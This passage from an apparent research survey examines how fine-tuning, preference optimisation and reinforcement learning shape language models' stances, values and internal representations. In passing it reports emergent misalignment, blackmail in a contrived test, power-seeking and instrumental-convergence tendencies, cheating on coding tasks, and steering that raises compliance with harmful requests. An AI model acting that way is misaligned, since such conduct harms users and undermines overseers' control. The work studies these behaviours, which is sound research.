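These runs were much smaller and narrower than commercial preference training. Lee's GPT-2 run stopped after about 6,700 pairs, whereas the contractors for InstructGPT ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each run also had one target, while a commercial dataset rewards many qualities, some of which conflict. A model that has to be both helpful and harmless must distinguish between requests, so a constant offset would work less well for it than for a model that only has to stop swearing.

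The starting models were also unusual. Lee and Yang applied DPO to models with no assistant training, which still had all the toxicity learned from their pretraining data. Preference training normally begins after supervised tuning, when the model already avoids much of this language. Jiang and colleagues instead started with an assistant that had completed its post-training.

Some design choices also limited how much the models could change. Yang and colleagues adjusted the penalty for diverging from the original model to preserve its general language ability, which partly explains the small changes. However, the released pairs that Wang examined also had average cosines above 0.99, so the changes in weights were not unrealistically small. Jiang and colleagues trained only small LoRA add-ons, which may have prevented changes that full training would make.

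The training method could also matter. All these experiments used DPO on a fixed set of pairs. With PPO, a model learns from answers that it generates during training, so the answers change as the model does. This could take the model further from its starting point or lead it to exploit mistakes in the reward model. Yang and colleagues expect to find similar groups of neurons in models trained with RLHF, but they did not test any.

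The small runs show that preference training can greatly change what a model writes while leaving the neurons behind the old behaviour in place, so a large change in behaviour doesn't establish that training has reorganised the model's representations. Larger and more varied training might still reorganise them. A closer test of changes in value-related representations would start from a supervised checkpoint, train all the weights, and use pairs of answers that differ in their moral judgement but match in tone, length and vocabulary.

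## Supervised tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning separated

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference optimisation and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) could each explain how an assistant differs from its base model. To separate their effects, researchers have tested models repeatedly during training, trained copies of the same model with different methods and used the checkpoints that some developers publish after each stage.

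In the studies reviewed here, most of the stances that models express on contested questions come from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference optimisation on standard data changes these stances less, but it can change them drastically if the preferred and rejected answers take opposite sides. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics and code disturbs earlier alignment less than SFT on the same subjects. Most of this evidence comes from models' answers. The few comparisons of activations suggest that preference optimisation can make an existing direction in a model's activations affect its behaviour without changing the direction itself.

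### Stances learned from example answers

Bhatia and colleagues trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They drew their test questions from a collection written by people in 75 countries, choosing 50 that called for a value judgement on each of 11 topics, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. At each checkpoint during training, the model answered all 550 questions five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or took no side. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these ratings and agreed with 92%.

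SFT changed the stances quickly. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and that probability was close to its peak after 9% of the training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of AI-written tasks and answers, raised the neutral probability by 0.01 and the supportive one by 0.15. These shifts matched the stances in the data. Among the examples related to the test topics, 72.3% were neutral in WildChat and 67% were supportive in Alpaca, although neither dataset was meant to teach opinions.

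A neutral answer can be a balanced discussion or a refusal. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals. Much of the shift towards neutrality may therefore be the model learning to decline, and a model that declines to discuss immigration could still represent the arguments as before.

SFT can also pass on the effects of another model's preference training. OpenAI tuned GPT-3.5 with RLHF, so a model that learns to copy its answers acquires some effects of RLHF without any preference training of its own. Finding that a change occurred during SFT therefore doesn't show where the values came from.

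Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports a similar result for much larger models. The team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the production models, which had gone through every training stage. The SFT-only and production models behaved very similarly on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that looked harmful, and programming tasks that allowed cheating. The team concludes that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-related properties, but doesn't extend this conclusion to other model families. The later stages could still have changed how the production models arrive at similar answers.

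*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, a follow-up by the same Google DeepMind team, found that removing undesirable examples from the SFT data often did not remove the corresponding trait. The traits studied included negative emotion, confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived test. A trait may therefore be hard to trace to particular examples even when SFT is clearly its source.

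### Why standard preference data has less effect

Bhatia and colleagues continued training their SFT models with PPO, DPO and SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no frozen reference model. They used two standard datasets: UltraFeedback, which contains answers rated by AI, and HH-RLHF, in which people compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. They report minimal or no change in the models' values. Each cell in the table gives the change in the probability of a supportive, a neutral and an opposing answer, in that order, after training on UltraFeedback.

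| Method | Abortion | Immigration | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.05 / −0.05 / +0.01 | +0.11 / −0.10 / 0.00 | +0.20 / −0.18 / −0.01 |
| DPO | +0.07 / −0.13 / +0.06 | +0.02 / −0.12 / +0.10 | +0.01 / −0.10 / +0.10 |
| SimPO | +0.11 / −0.10 / 0.00 | +0.18 / −0.17 / −0.01 | +0.27 / −0.24 / −0.03 |

Preference optimisation had less effect than SFT on WildChat, but "minimal" understates several of these changes. SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27, and its effect on support for immigration (0.18) was slightly larger than that of SFT on Alpaca (0.15).

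Neutral answers became less common in all nine cases. The main example started from a model tuned on WildChat, which contains many refusals. Raters who reward helpful answers would tend to penalise refusals, so preference training may have undone some of what the model learned in SFT. This would make the model take a side more often without necessarily changing which side it takes.

The team attributes the small effects to a low "value gap" in standard preference data, meaning that the preferred and rejected answers express nearly the same values. To measure the gap, they rated the stance of each answer in a pair as probabilities of supportive, neutral and opposing, then calculated the distance between the two sets of probabilities. If the preferred answer is rated 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10, and the rejected answer 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, the distance is 0.07. If one answer were entirely supportive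 and the other entirely opposing, it would be 1.41.

Most pairs in both datasets had a very small gap and differed mainly in length, tone or writing style. The DPO gradient implies that training on such pairs gives the model little information about values. A change in activations after training on these datasets is therefore more likely to reflect style than morality, which matters for the wider claim about reorganised values.

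### Pairs that disagree about values

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues created preference data with a large value gap. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answer each of 9,453 prompts related to their topics twice, once supporting a position and once opposing it. They marked the supportive answer as preferred in one set of runs and the opposing answer in another. The table shows results for Llama 3 3B after SFT on WildChat. The first figure is the rise in supportive answers when training favoured support, and the second is the rise in opposing answers when training favoured opposition.

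| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 0.00 / +0.08 | +0.53 / +0.46 | +0.15 / +0.02 |
| Abortion | −0.01 / +0.01 | +0.84 / +0.90 | +0.43 / 0.00 |
| Death penalty | 0.00 / +0.14 | +0.30 / +0.81 | −0.01 / −0.01 |

DPO can overturn the stances that SFT produced. The team concludes from results like those for immigration that DPO amplifies stances the SFT model already leaned towards and only partly shifts the model towards others. The other topics fit this account less well. On abortion, DPO produced nearly complete opposition as easily as support, and on the death penalty it moved the model much further towards opposition.

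The difference between the methods may also come partly from their learning rates, which control the size of each training step. The learning rate was 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO and SimPO. These rates are common for each method, but they make it hard to tell how much of DPO's larger effect comes from its objective.

PPO's apparent stability depends on the starting model. The team attributes it to the penalty for moving away from the SFT model. However, when they started from the Llama model tuned on Alpaca, training towards opposition raised opposing answers by 0.16 to 0.54, depending on the topic. One possible reason is that PPO can only reinforce answers the model produces, and a model that readily gives opinions will produce the desired one more often than a model that has learned to decline. This result rests on one model, because the published figures for Qwen3 4B tuned on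 Alpaca repeat the Llama figures exactly, apparently through a copying error.

All these experiments measured only the models' answers, so they don't show whether DPO produced opposition to abortion by changing how the model represents the subject or by connecting an unchanged representation to different words. Probing and steering these checkpoints would be a good way to find out, because the change in stance is large and the preference stage clearly caused it.

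### Six preference methods compared from the inside

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared the activations of models tuned with six methods: PPO, DPO, SimPO, KTO, ORPO and GRPO. KTO learns from single answers marked as good or bad. ORPO combines ordinary SFT with a preference term. GRPO generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

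The team applied each method to three small models, using versions of UltraFeedback. They then trained linear probes to distinguish preferred from rejected answers. The table gives the accuracy at the layer where each probe worked best.

| Method | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.6% | 84.4% | 89.0% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 84.7% | 89.0% |
| SimPO | 76.6% | 84.6% | 89.1% |
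| DPO | 76.7% | 80.3% | 84.7% |
| ORPO | 76.9% | 78.6% | 85.4% |
| GRPO | 81.8% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| KTO | 92.2% | 95.8% | 97.0% |

KTO and GRPO made preferred answers easier to distinguish in all three model families. DPO and ORPO made them harder to distinguish in Llama and Qwen. PPO and SimPO changed almost nothing. The team concludes that different objectives reshape a model's representations in different ways, even if its behaviour improves similarly.

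These probes are probably weak evidence about values. The two answers in most UltraFeedback pairs differ little in the values they express, so a probe that separates preferred from rejected answers must rely mainly on quality and style. The paper calls its starting models "base" models, but they were assistants that had already been through post-training. The results therefore describe the effect of further preference training, not the change from base model to assistant.

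The methods are also hard to compare because their probes were not all tested on the same data. The team took each probe's examples from the version of UltraFeedback that matched the training method. KTO's version, which no other method used, lists good and bad answers separately instead of in pairs. The most striking result in the table could therefore come from differences in the test data.

DPO and SimPO make a fairer comparison, since they used the same version of the data and the same learning rate. PPO and GRPO also used the same version of the data as each other, but the PPO run included a penalty for diverging from the starting model and the GRPO run did not. The penalty may explain part of the difference between them.

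ORPO seriously damaged two of the models. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability scored out of 10, Llama fell from 6.33 to 2.12 and Qwen from 7.35 to 5.41, possibly because the learning rate for ORPO was ten times that for DPO. In a model that can barely hold a conversation, lower separability may be a symptom of general damage and doesn't show what ORPO does to preferences when it works properly. The DPO result is more interesting because DPO lowered separability in Llama and Qwen while their MT-Bench scores rose slightly.

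The probe results for PPO and SimPO are so close to those of the starting models that these methods may hardly have changed the models. Training updated only small LoRA add-ons to the attention layers, which limited how much any method could change the models.

The paper attributes KTO's high separability to a setting that penalises bad answers more heavily than it rewards good ones. But the listed settings give both kinds of answer a weight of 1.0, so this can't be the explanation.

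### Features from small dictionaries

Sinha and colleagues also trained crosscoders to see how individual features changed. They report that DPO rotated shared features, ORPO weakened them and KTO reused them constructively. These changes would be direct evidence of reorganisation, but the method is too weak to establish that they occurred.

Between 94% and 97% of the features in these crosscoders were "dead": they never became active. For nearly every model, the team also labelled a feature as specific to the tuned model if the tuned version of its direction was even slightly longer than the original, because they set the cut-off at 0.5, the value for two directions of equal length. The earlier work on crosscoders showed that even a cut-off of 0.9 on a similar scale can produce false positives.

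The team trained each method's crosscoder on the layers around that method's best probe. In Llama, which has 28 layers, these were layers 12 to 14 for DPO, 23 to 25 for KTO and 24 to 26 for ORPO. An apparent difference between DPO and KTO could therefore be a difference between the middle and upper layers of the network.

The team trained its sparse autoencoders on only 200,000 tokens, in batches of 2,048. That is about 98 steps, so training ended before the learning rate had finished its planned 100-step warm-up. The description is also inconsistent, because it gives a dictionary size of 4,096 features but the team tracked features with higher numbers, such as 6910 and 15132.

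Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no causal tests such as ablation or patching. Their study gives good reason not to assume that all preference methods have the same internal effect, but its ranking of the methods needs to be repeated with full training and with the same test answers and layers for every method.

### Refusal with matched data

Another experiment compared training objectives for refusal, keeping the data as similar as possible. It started from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and used 16,000 general instructions and 4,000 safety examples. One copy of each model received ordinary SFT, one received SFT with added chains of reasoning, and one received ORPO.

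In all three model families, the refusal directions after SFT and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction after SFT with reasoning. Adding a preference term to SFT therefore changed the direction less than adding reasoning did. This fits Du and colleagues' finding that SFT alone can change the refusal direction.

SFT and ORPO are similar partly by design, because ORPO's objective includes SFT. The reasoning copies also learned from different text, since a stronger model wrote the chains of reasoning. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of an objective from the effect of what the model learned to write.

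The depth at which refusal appeared depended on the measurement. In Llama, the length of the refusal direction after SFT peaked around layers 20 to 24 of 32, while the copies trained with the other two methods had no such clear peak. Patching the residual stream affected refusal most in the late layers for all three kinds of training, which is unsurprising because other transplants of the whole residual stream also peak late.

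### SFT and reinforcement learning on the same subjects

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied how further training on mathematics or programming affects an assistant's existing alignment. They used four instruct models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained some copies on written solutions through SFT and others on their own solutions through RLVR.

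The team then tested 15 aspects of alignment, including refusal, truthfulness, flattery of the user and power-seeking. SFT changed the scores by 4.96 percentage points on average and RLVR by 1.53. After SFT, scores improved about as often as they declined.

For seven of these concepts, the team also averaged the activations for examples that displayed a behaviour, such as seeking power, and for examples that did not. They measured the distance between the two averages before and after training. SFT reduced this distance for several concepts, most noticeably refusal and power-seeking, while RLVR mostly preserved it. The size of the change correlated with the change in behaviour, with absolute correlations between 0.57 and 0.95.

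A smaller distance doesn't necessarily mean lower separability, because the scatter may have shrunk in proportion. Elcock and colleagues report only the distance, so "compressed" is accurate, but claiming "less separable" would require measuring the scatter too.

A smaller distance correlated with worse behaviour for refusal, but with better behaviour for power-seeking and flattery. The team suggests that some directions may represent the absence of the behaviour, or that the scoring is reversed. In any case, a shrinking distance is not a reliable sign that a model has lost its alignment. Several points in each correlation are also checkpoints from the same training run, so they are not independent.

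One possible reason RLVR changed so little is that it penalised divergence from the starting model, while ordinary SFT did not. To test this, the team added such a penalty to SFT for two of the models. As they increased its strength from 0 to 0.5, the average change in a more detailed set of scores fell from 4.68 points to 2.29. In one of these models, the distance for refusal recovered from 87% of its original value to 92%.

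The penalty probably isn't the whole explanation, because its strength in the RLVR runs was only 0.005. The two versions calculate the penalty differently, but a hundredfold difference is hard to dismiss. A better explanation may be that RLVR trains a model on its own answers, to which it already assigns high probability. Mukherjee and colleagues gave the same reason for the small weight changes they observed. The learning rate was also two to four times higher for SFT.

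None of these runs used human preferences, so they can't show how RLHF affects the same concepts. They show that training on ordinary mathematics solutions can disturb a model's alignment-related directions, and that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily disturb them.

### Published checkpoints from each stage

Published checkpoints let outsiders trace a representation from the base model to the final assistant. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) did this with OLMo-2-32B, and its results bear most directly on the preference stage. The researchers steered the final model along a direction for valence, meaning how positive or negative an internal state is, while it wrote a set of transcripts. They then had the base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints process the same transcripts, with and without steering, and tested whether valence influenced the model's choices.

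The influence grew markedly at the DPO stage and fell slightly after RLVR, but the valence directions calculated from the different checkpoints had cosine similarities close to 1. The paper concludes that DPO used an existing valence representation. This resembles model D in the two-dimensional example, where the only change was in how the later layers read the representation. Comparing only the directions would have missed the effect of DPO.

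The final model wrote the transcripts, which is a possible weakness because the DPO checkpoint is probably more similar to that model than the SFT checkpoint is. G. and Lindsey found that models process their own text differently from other text, so some of the increase at the DPO stage could occur because the transcripts resemble the DPO checkpoint's own writing. Having each checkpoint write its own transcripts would test this. The result may also not extend to moral values.

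Other representations change mainly during SFT. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how well OLMo-2-7B keeps track of information it has just read. Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after SFT and then levelled off. Recall failures fell from 194 to 58 per 400 after SFT, then only to 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. The paper warns that such comparisons don't isolate the effect of an objective or establish when the underlying representation formed.

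The same paper followed a version of Olmo 3 through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's recall in the harder condition fell from 0.590 to 0.510, but the probe's accuracy showed no clear trend. Like the valence result, this suggests that training can change whether a model uses information even when a probe can still read it.

Preference optimisation does change activations more generally. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) measured the effective rank of activations in Tülu 3.1 8B, which is roughly the number of directions along which they vary. Effective rank rose during SFT and DPO and fell during RLVR. The measure is not specific to values, because a model could spread its activations over more directions when it distinguishes more topics, formats or styles.

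### Behaviour that rises and falls between stages

A model's behaviour may also move in opposite directions in successive stages. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested OLMo-3 checkpoints on 76 items about instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all find it useful to gain power or preserve themselves. The share of answers that showed this tendency was 25% after SFT, 38% after DPO and 46% after 200 steps of RLVR, then fell to 12% by the end of RLVR.

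Comparing only the SFT and final models would suggest that later training reduced the tendency, and would miss the rise at the DPO stage. But that rise is uncertain. Eighteen items changed towards instrumental answers and eight changed away from them. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. The fall between the SFT and final models has better support. Thirteen items changed away from instrumental answers and three towards them, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time under the same assumption.

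*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined unintended habits that Tülu 3 models picked up from their SFT data. DPO and RLVR strengthened some of these habits and weakened others, without a clear pattern, but generally did not remove them. Preference optimisation may therefore adjust how strongly a model expresses something it learned during SFT, in which case crediting either stage alone would be misleading.

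### Separating a stage from what came before it

Even with a checkpoint from every stage, it is hard to separate the stages' effects, because each stage starts from the result of the previous one. If a behaviour appears after DPO, DPO might have produced it in any model, or only in one that had received that particular SFT. A stage may also include more than its name suggests. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes separate SFT, preference-tuning and reinforcement learning stages for a reasoning model and a conversational one. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) explains that the conversational model's SFT began from the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint, so comparing the conversational SFT checkpoint with the base model measures two rounds of SFT. The conversational model's preference data also included pairs judged by GPT models, so its DPO stage doesn't isolate the effect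 of human preferences.

One way to deal with inherited effects is to vary the order of the training stages. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five sequences: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO, SFT followed by GRPO, and SFT followed by both methods in either order. Before the final stage, the researchers generally train on balanced data so that the model usually has no strong preference for either of the two groups whose values they study. If DPO has the same effect directly after SFT as after GRPO, that effect probably doesn't depend on GRPO. Existing models allow a rougher comparison. Among those Laubrock studied, OLMo 2 7B received DPO before reinforcement learning, and Apertus 1.5 8B received it afterwards.

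*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) instead tries to remove values from the SFT stage. It sampled 50,000 examples from the Tülu 3 SFT data and used another model to discard any relevant to at least one of 66 values. It then trained base models on 19,748 of the remaining examples and used the resulting models as starting points for DPO. This would make it easier to attribute changes in value-related activations to the preference data. But given Google DeepMind's difficulty in removing traits by filtering, it would be safer to measure the SFT model's stances and activations before DPO than to assume they are neutral.

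## Whether the base model already holds the preferences that tuning expresses

Some of an assistant's representations already exist in the base model. Base models distinguish moral foundations, and DPO seems to have used an existing valence direction in OLMo-2-32B. Others, such as the refusal direction in OLMo-3, look mostly new. These cases fit two accounts of where an assistant's preferences come from. Tuning may build evaluative structure that the base model lacked (the construction account). Or the base model may already be able to represent many characters with different preferences, and tuning makes one of them the default (the selection account). The evidence favours selection for the assistant's general character, but it is much more limited for preferences, because the most detailed study of them tested only tuned models.

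### What each account predicts

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out the selection account in detail. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, a base model has to keep track of what each of them wants. Marks and colleagues use the term "persona" for a character that a model can simulate in this way. They propose that post-training refines the model's picture of one persona, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the post-trained model behaves. On this account, tuning determines which persona responds, rather than mainly teaching format, as the superficial alignment hypothesis proposes.

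On this view, each training example works like evidence about the Assistant's character. Suppose a model starts with a 99% probability that the Assistant is a careful programmer and a 1% probability that it is a malicious one. The careful programmer leaves a security hole in 1% of programs and the malicious one in 50%. The probability of malice rises to 34% after one program with a hole and to 96% after two. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would have written it, and the probabilities would have stayed the same.

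Marks and colleagues cite two findings that match this pattern, although gradient descent doesn't literally calculate these odds. Models trained to write insecure code can go on to express a desire to harm people, an effect known as emergent misalignment. This broader change doesn't occur when the training prompts explicitly request insecure code.

If the selection account is right, directions that describe the Assistant's character should already exist in the base model and affect the text it writes. If the construction account is right, those directions should be weak or absent, although a probe might still pick up something related, such as tone.

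The selection and construction accounts also differ on how personas relate to one another. Under selection, personas should share evaluative representations, since one network has to represent what all of them like and dislike. Under construction, a probe for the Assistant's preferences should largely fail on other characters. But tuning could also build a new mechanism that every persona then uses, so a probe's success across personas in a tuned model doesn't establish whether the mechanism existed before tuning.

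Finally, if tuning selects preferences the base model already holds, training on one value should also shift the values that tend to accompany it in characters from the pretraining text, and we should be able to forecast those shifts from the base model. If tuning constructs new preferences, its effects should stay closer to the training examples.

### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped the characters that Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B can play. They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. They averaged the middle-layer activations over each role's answers to get a vector for that role, then looked for the directions along which these vectors varied most.

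In all three models, the strongest direction ran from dramatic or fantastical characters, such as bards, to professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The default assistant was 3% of the range from the professional end. On each of the next nine directions, it was at least 27% of the range from either end. The team defined the assistant axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average activation over the roles.

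The tuned models' behaviour depends on this axis. Prompts that told a model to adopt a harmful persona produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time. In Qwen and Llama, keeping the activations from falling below a typical assistant level on the axis cut these harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four ability tests. This worked best at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama, well above the middle.

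Position on the axis does not measure how moral a character is. In Qwen, the "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful answers. Moving along the axis changes which character the model plays, which can change the values it expresses without changing how it represents them.

In one of two experiments on base models, researchers ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B on role-play answers from its instruct version. The base model's three strongest directions had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the instruct model. The two versions' vectors for the same role all had cosines above 0.99, but this is less informative because average activations often share a large component that raises their cosines. The researchers subtracted the average before computing the three directions, so the agreement between those directions is better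 evidence.

Even so, the instruct model wrote the text given to both models. A bard's answer differs from a consultant's in vocabulary and tone, and any competent language model should register the difference. The result suggests that tuning left the main distinctions between characters in place, but it doesn't show whether the base model would produce the Assistant's answers itself.

In the other experiment, Lu and colleagues steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B with the axis from the instruct versions. The base models continued openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". When steered towards the Assistant, they wrote more often as therapists and consultants, less often as people with a religious or spiritual purpose, and more often used self-descriptions such as "friendly" and "kind". Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly comes from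 helpful human characters in the base model, and that post-training adds associations such as being an AI.

This is better evidence for selection, because the direction changed what the base models wrote. It has the same limits as the earlier finding that a chat model's refusal direction can make a base model refuse. The base model may rarely produce the signal on its own, and some of the helpful characters may come from chatbot conversations in its pretraining data.

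Marks and colleagues cite as further evidence of reuse that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually work on its tuned version too. In GPT-4o, a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Marks and colleagues caution that some representations in tuned models are new, and that researchers may find reused ones more often because they may be easier to interpret. They are also unsure how complete their account is, and whether it will still hold as developers use more reinforcement learning. A reader replying to *the persona selection model* on the forum LessWrong called this last question especially important, and pointed to the scenario *AI 2027*, in which such training has a significant effect once it uses more computing power than pretraining.

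### A direction for preferred tasks

The assistant axis describes a character as a whole. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that represents what the current character prefers. They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time and recorded which one each model chose to complete. The pool of 6,000 tasks included mathematics, everyday requests, fiction and harmful requests.

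From these choices they calculated a utility for each task, which is higher the more readily the model chooses that task. As in InstructGPT's reward model, the chance of choosing one option over another depends on the difference between their utilities. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the activation at the end of each task's prompt, and called the probe's weights the preference vector.

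| Measurement | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the utilities of new tasks | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| The same, for topics left out of training | 0.834 | 0.872 |
| Change in the chance of choosing a task, from negative to positive steering | 0.94 | 0.06 |

In both models, the probe beat a similar probe trained on a text-embedding model, so it detected more than the topic of the task. In Gemma, the team also added the vector to one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's, at layer 23 of 62. At the highest strength shown, the chance of choosing the favoured task ranged from about 1% to 99%, depending on the sign. Random directions of the same length had no effect.

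Steering barely worked in Qwen, although the probe was more accurate. The test used only ten pairs of tasks at each layer, and Qwen may be harder to steer because it sends each token through only some of its components. Still, this is a clear case of a direction that predicts choices well but gives experimenters little control over them.

These utilities cover willingness to solve an equation as well as to help with a fraud, so they are not moral values. Steering Gemma's default assistant towards higher preference raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. The vector may therefore represent something like how favourable a task seems to the current character, which in an assistant partly reflects training to refuse.

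### What happens when the persona changes

Gilg and colleagues then told Gemma to play other characters, including a cruel one that enjoys causing harm. They wrote answers to matched harmful and harmless requests into the assistant's turn and scored them with the original probe. The harmful answers scored 4.52 lower than the harmless ones for the default assistant, but 1.15 higher for the cruel character. The text-embedding probe's scores did not reverse, so the wording of the conversation alone probably doesn't explain the change.

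This reversal appeared only in Gemma, at the end of the assistant's turn. The gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank without changing sign at the end of the user's turn in Gemma and at both positions in Qwen.

The team also fitted separate utilities for six prompted characters and tested whether the default assistant's probe could predict them. For all six, the probe did better than a fair baseline, which assumes that each character has the same preferences as the assistant. The cruel character's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's utilities but +0.243 with the probe's predictions. A probe can improve slightly on the baseline by smoothing out noise in the assistant's utilities, but smoothing alone wouldn't turn a negative correlation positive.

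A correlation of 0.243 is still weak, accounting for about 6% of the variance. Across 30 pairs of prompted characters, a probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the preferences of the character it was trained on, and only 0.43 with those of the character whose activations it was applied to. The characters seem to share some preference information, but each probe also depends heavily on features specific to one character.

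Steering transferred better, with the assistant's vector moving the choices of all six characters from about 5% to 95% on average. It could even make the cruel character choose a harmless task, which counts against the idea that the vector merely strengthens obedience to the character prompt. In open conversation, the vector made the cruel character sound crueller but did not make the default assistant cruel, as we would expect if the vector's meaning depends on who is speaking.

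All these characters came from prompts, which leave the weights unchanged. Gilg and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to take on a sadistic character. The probe trained on the default assistant had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the probe trained on the sadist had a correlation of +0.05 with the assistant's. They suggest that fine-tuning installed a partly separate preference structure, which would support the view that tuning creates preferences the base model didn't already hold.

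The comparison is confounded because the successful transfer between prompted characters was in Gemma and the failure was in Qwen. In Llama-3.1-8B, the instruct model's probe did transfer to characters trained into the weights with LoRA adapters. One was a malicious character whose preferences correlated at −0.14 with the original model's, but the probe's predictions still correlated at 0.25 with the character's preferences. Training a character into the weights therefore doesn't always prevent transfer. Testing both prompted and trained characters in one model would show whether model size, training method or the character matters most.

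Gilg and colleagues tested only post-trained models, which is the main limitation of their evidence on whether tuning selects preferences the base model already holds or constructs new ones. We would expect shared preference representations if tuning selects existing preferences, but post-training could also have created them. Repeating the analysis on Gemma's base version, with a prompt that sets up each character, would be a more direct test.

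### Preference labels before tuning

Pretrained activations contain some information about which answers people prefer. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained probes on activations from Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. On HH-RLHF, the probes were about 60% accurate, close to the 63% rate at which human annotators agree with one another. On Nectar, another preference dataset, their accuracy exceeded 75%. Accuracy peaked in the middle-to-late layers and was similar before and after tuning.

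A probe on Llama 2's activations reached 78.3% on Nectar, even though Llama 2 came out four months before the dataset, so the models had not simply memorised the labels.

Galatolo and Beloucif also report large gaps between the average activations of preferred and rejected answers, from 2.63 to 3.75 standard deviations. If a gap of 2.63 lay along one useful direction, a linear rule would sort about 91% of answers correctly, far more than the probes did on HH-RLHF. An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a gap of only about 0.5 standard deviations. When a measure adds up differences over many dimensions, chance alone can make it large. With 250 answers in each group and 1,000 independent, uninformative dimensions, the two averages would still be about √(1,000 × 2/250), or 2.8, standard deviations apart. Other tests in the paper, which allow for chance, suggest that the separation is real, but the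 probe accuracies are a better guide to its size.

Even an accurate probe would not show that the base model holds moral preferences, because most pairs in standard preference data differ mainly in quality and style, as the earlier experiments on stances showed. Training to predict web text would plausibly lead a model to represent whether an answer is clear, complete or rude, because the replies that follow depend on it.

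Galatolo and Beloucif, by contrast, conclude that alignment erases preferences unlike those the model was tuned on. They used PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people with diverse cultural backgrounds. Preferred and rejected answers had clearly different average activations in the pretrained version of Llama 3.2 1B, but the averages were closer together in the tuned version. If this conclusion is right, tuning would do more than select among preferences the base model already holds. However, as with the assistants trained further on mathematics and code, a smaller distance between averages doesn't by itself show that the two kinds of answer are harder to separate.

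### Forecasting which values move together

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* tests the third prediction, about how training on one value affects others. It uses 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, such as considering the interests of third parties. Public preference data covered 49 of them well enough for training. The researchers trained copies of four Olmo 3 and Qwen3 models, each on a single value, using DPO for one set of copies and SFT for another. They then tested every copy on all 66 values, in scenarios where two values supported different actions.

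Each effect's score is the change in support as a share of the greatest possible change in that direction. If training on honesty raises a model's support for fairness from 0.60 to 0.70, the score is 0.25, because support rose by 0.10 out of a possible 0.40. If support falls from 0.60 to 0.45, the score is −0.25, because it fell by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60.

The researchers predicted these effects by representing each value as a "persona vector", the average activation over answers that support the value minus the average over answers that oppose it, measured before any training on single values. Training on one value should promote another whose vector points in a similar direction. Across pairs of different values, the best activation-based methods reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, compared with 0.05 for comparing written descriptions of the values. Comparing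 the text of the example answers performed between the two.

A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about 20% of the variation in the ranking of effects. The method is limited because the similarity between honesty and fairness is the same in both directions, whereas training on honesty may affect fairness more than training on fairness affects honesty. The researchers estimate that no symmetrical measure could achieve a correlation above 0.89. That limit is generous because it treats random error in the measured effects as predictable, but the gap between 0.45 and 0.89 still leaves much to explain. Improving the example answers used to build the vectors did not help much.

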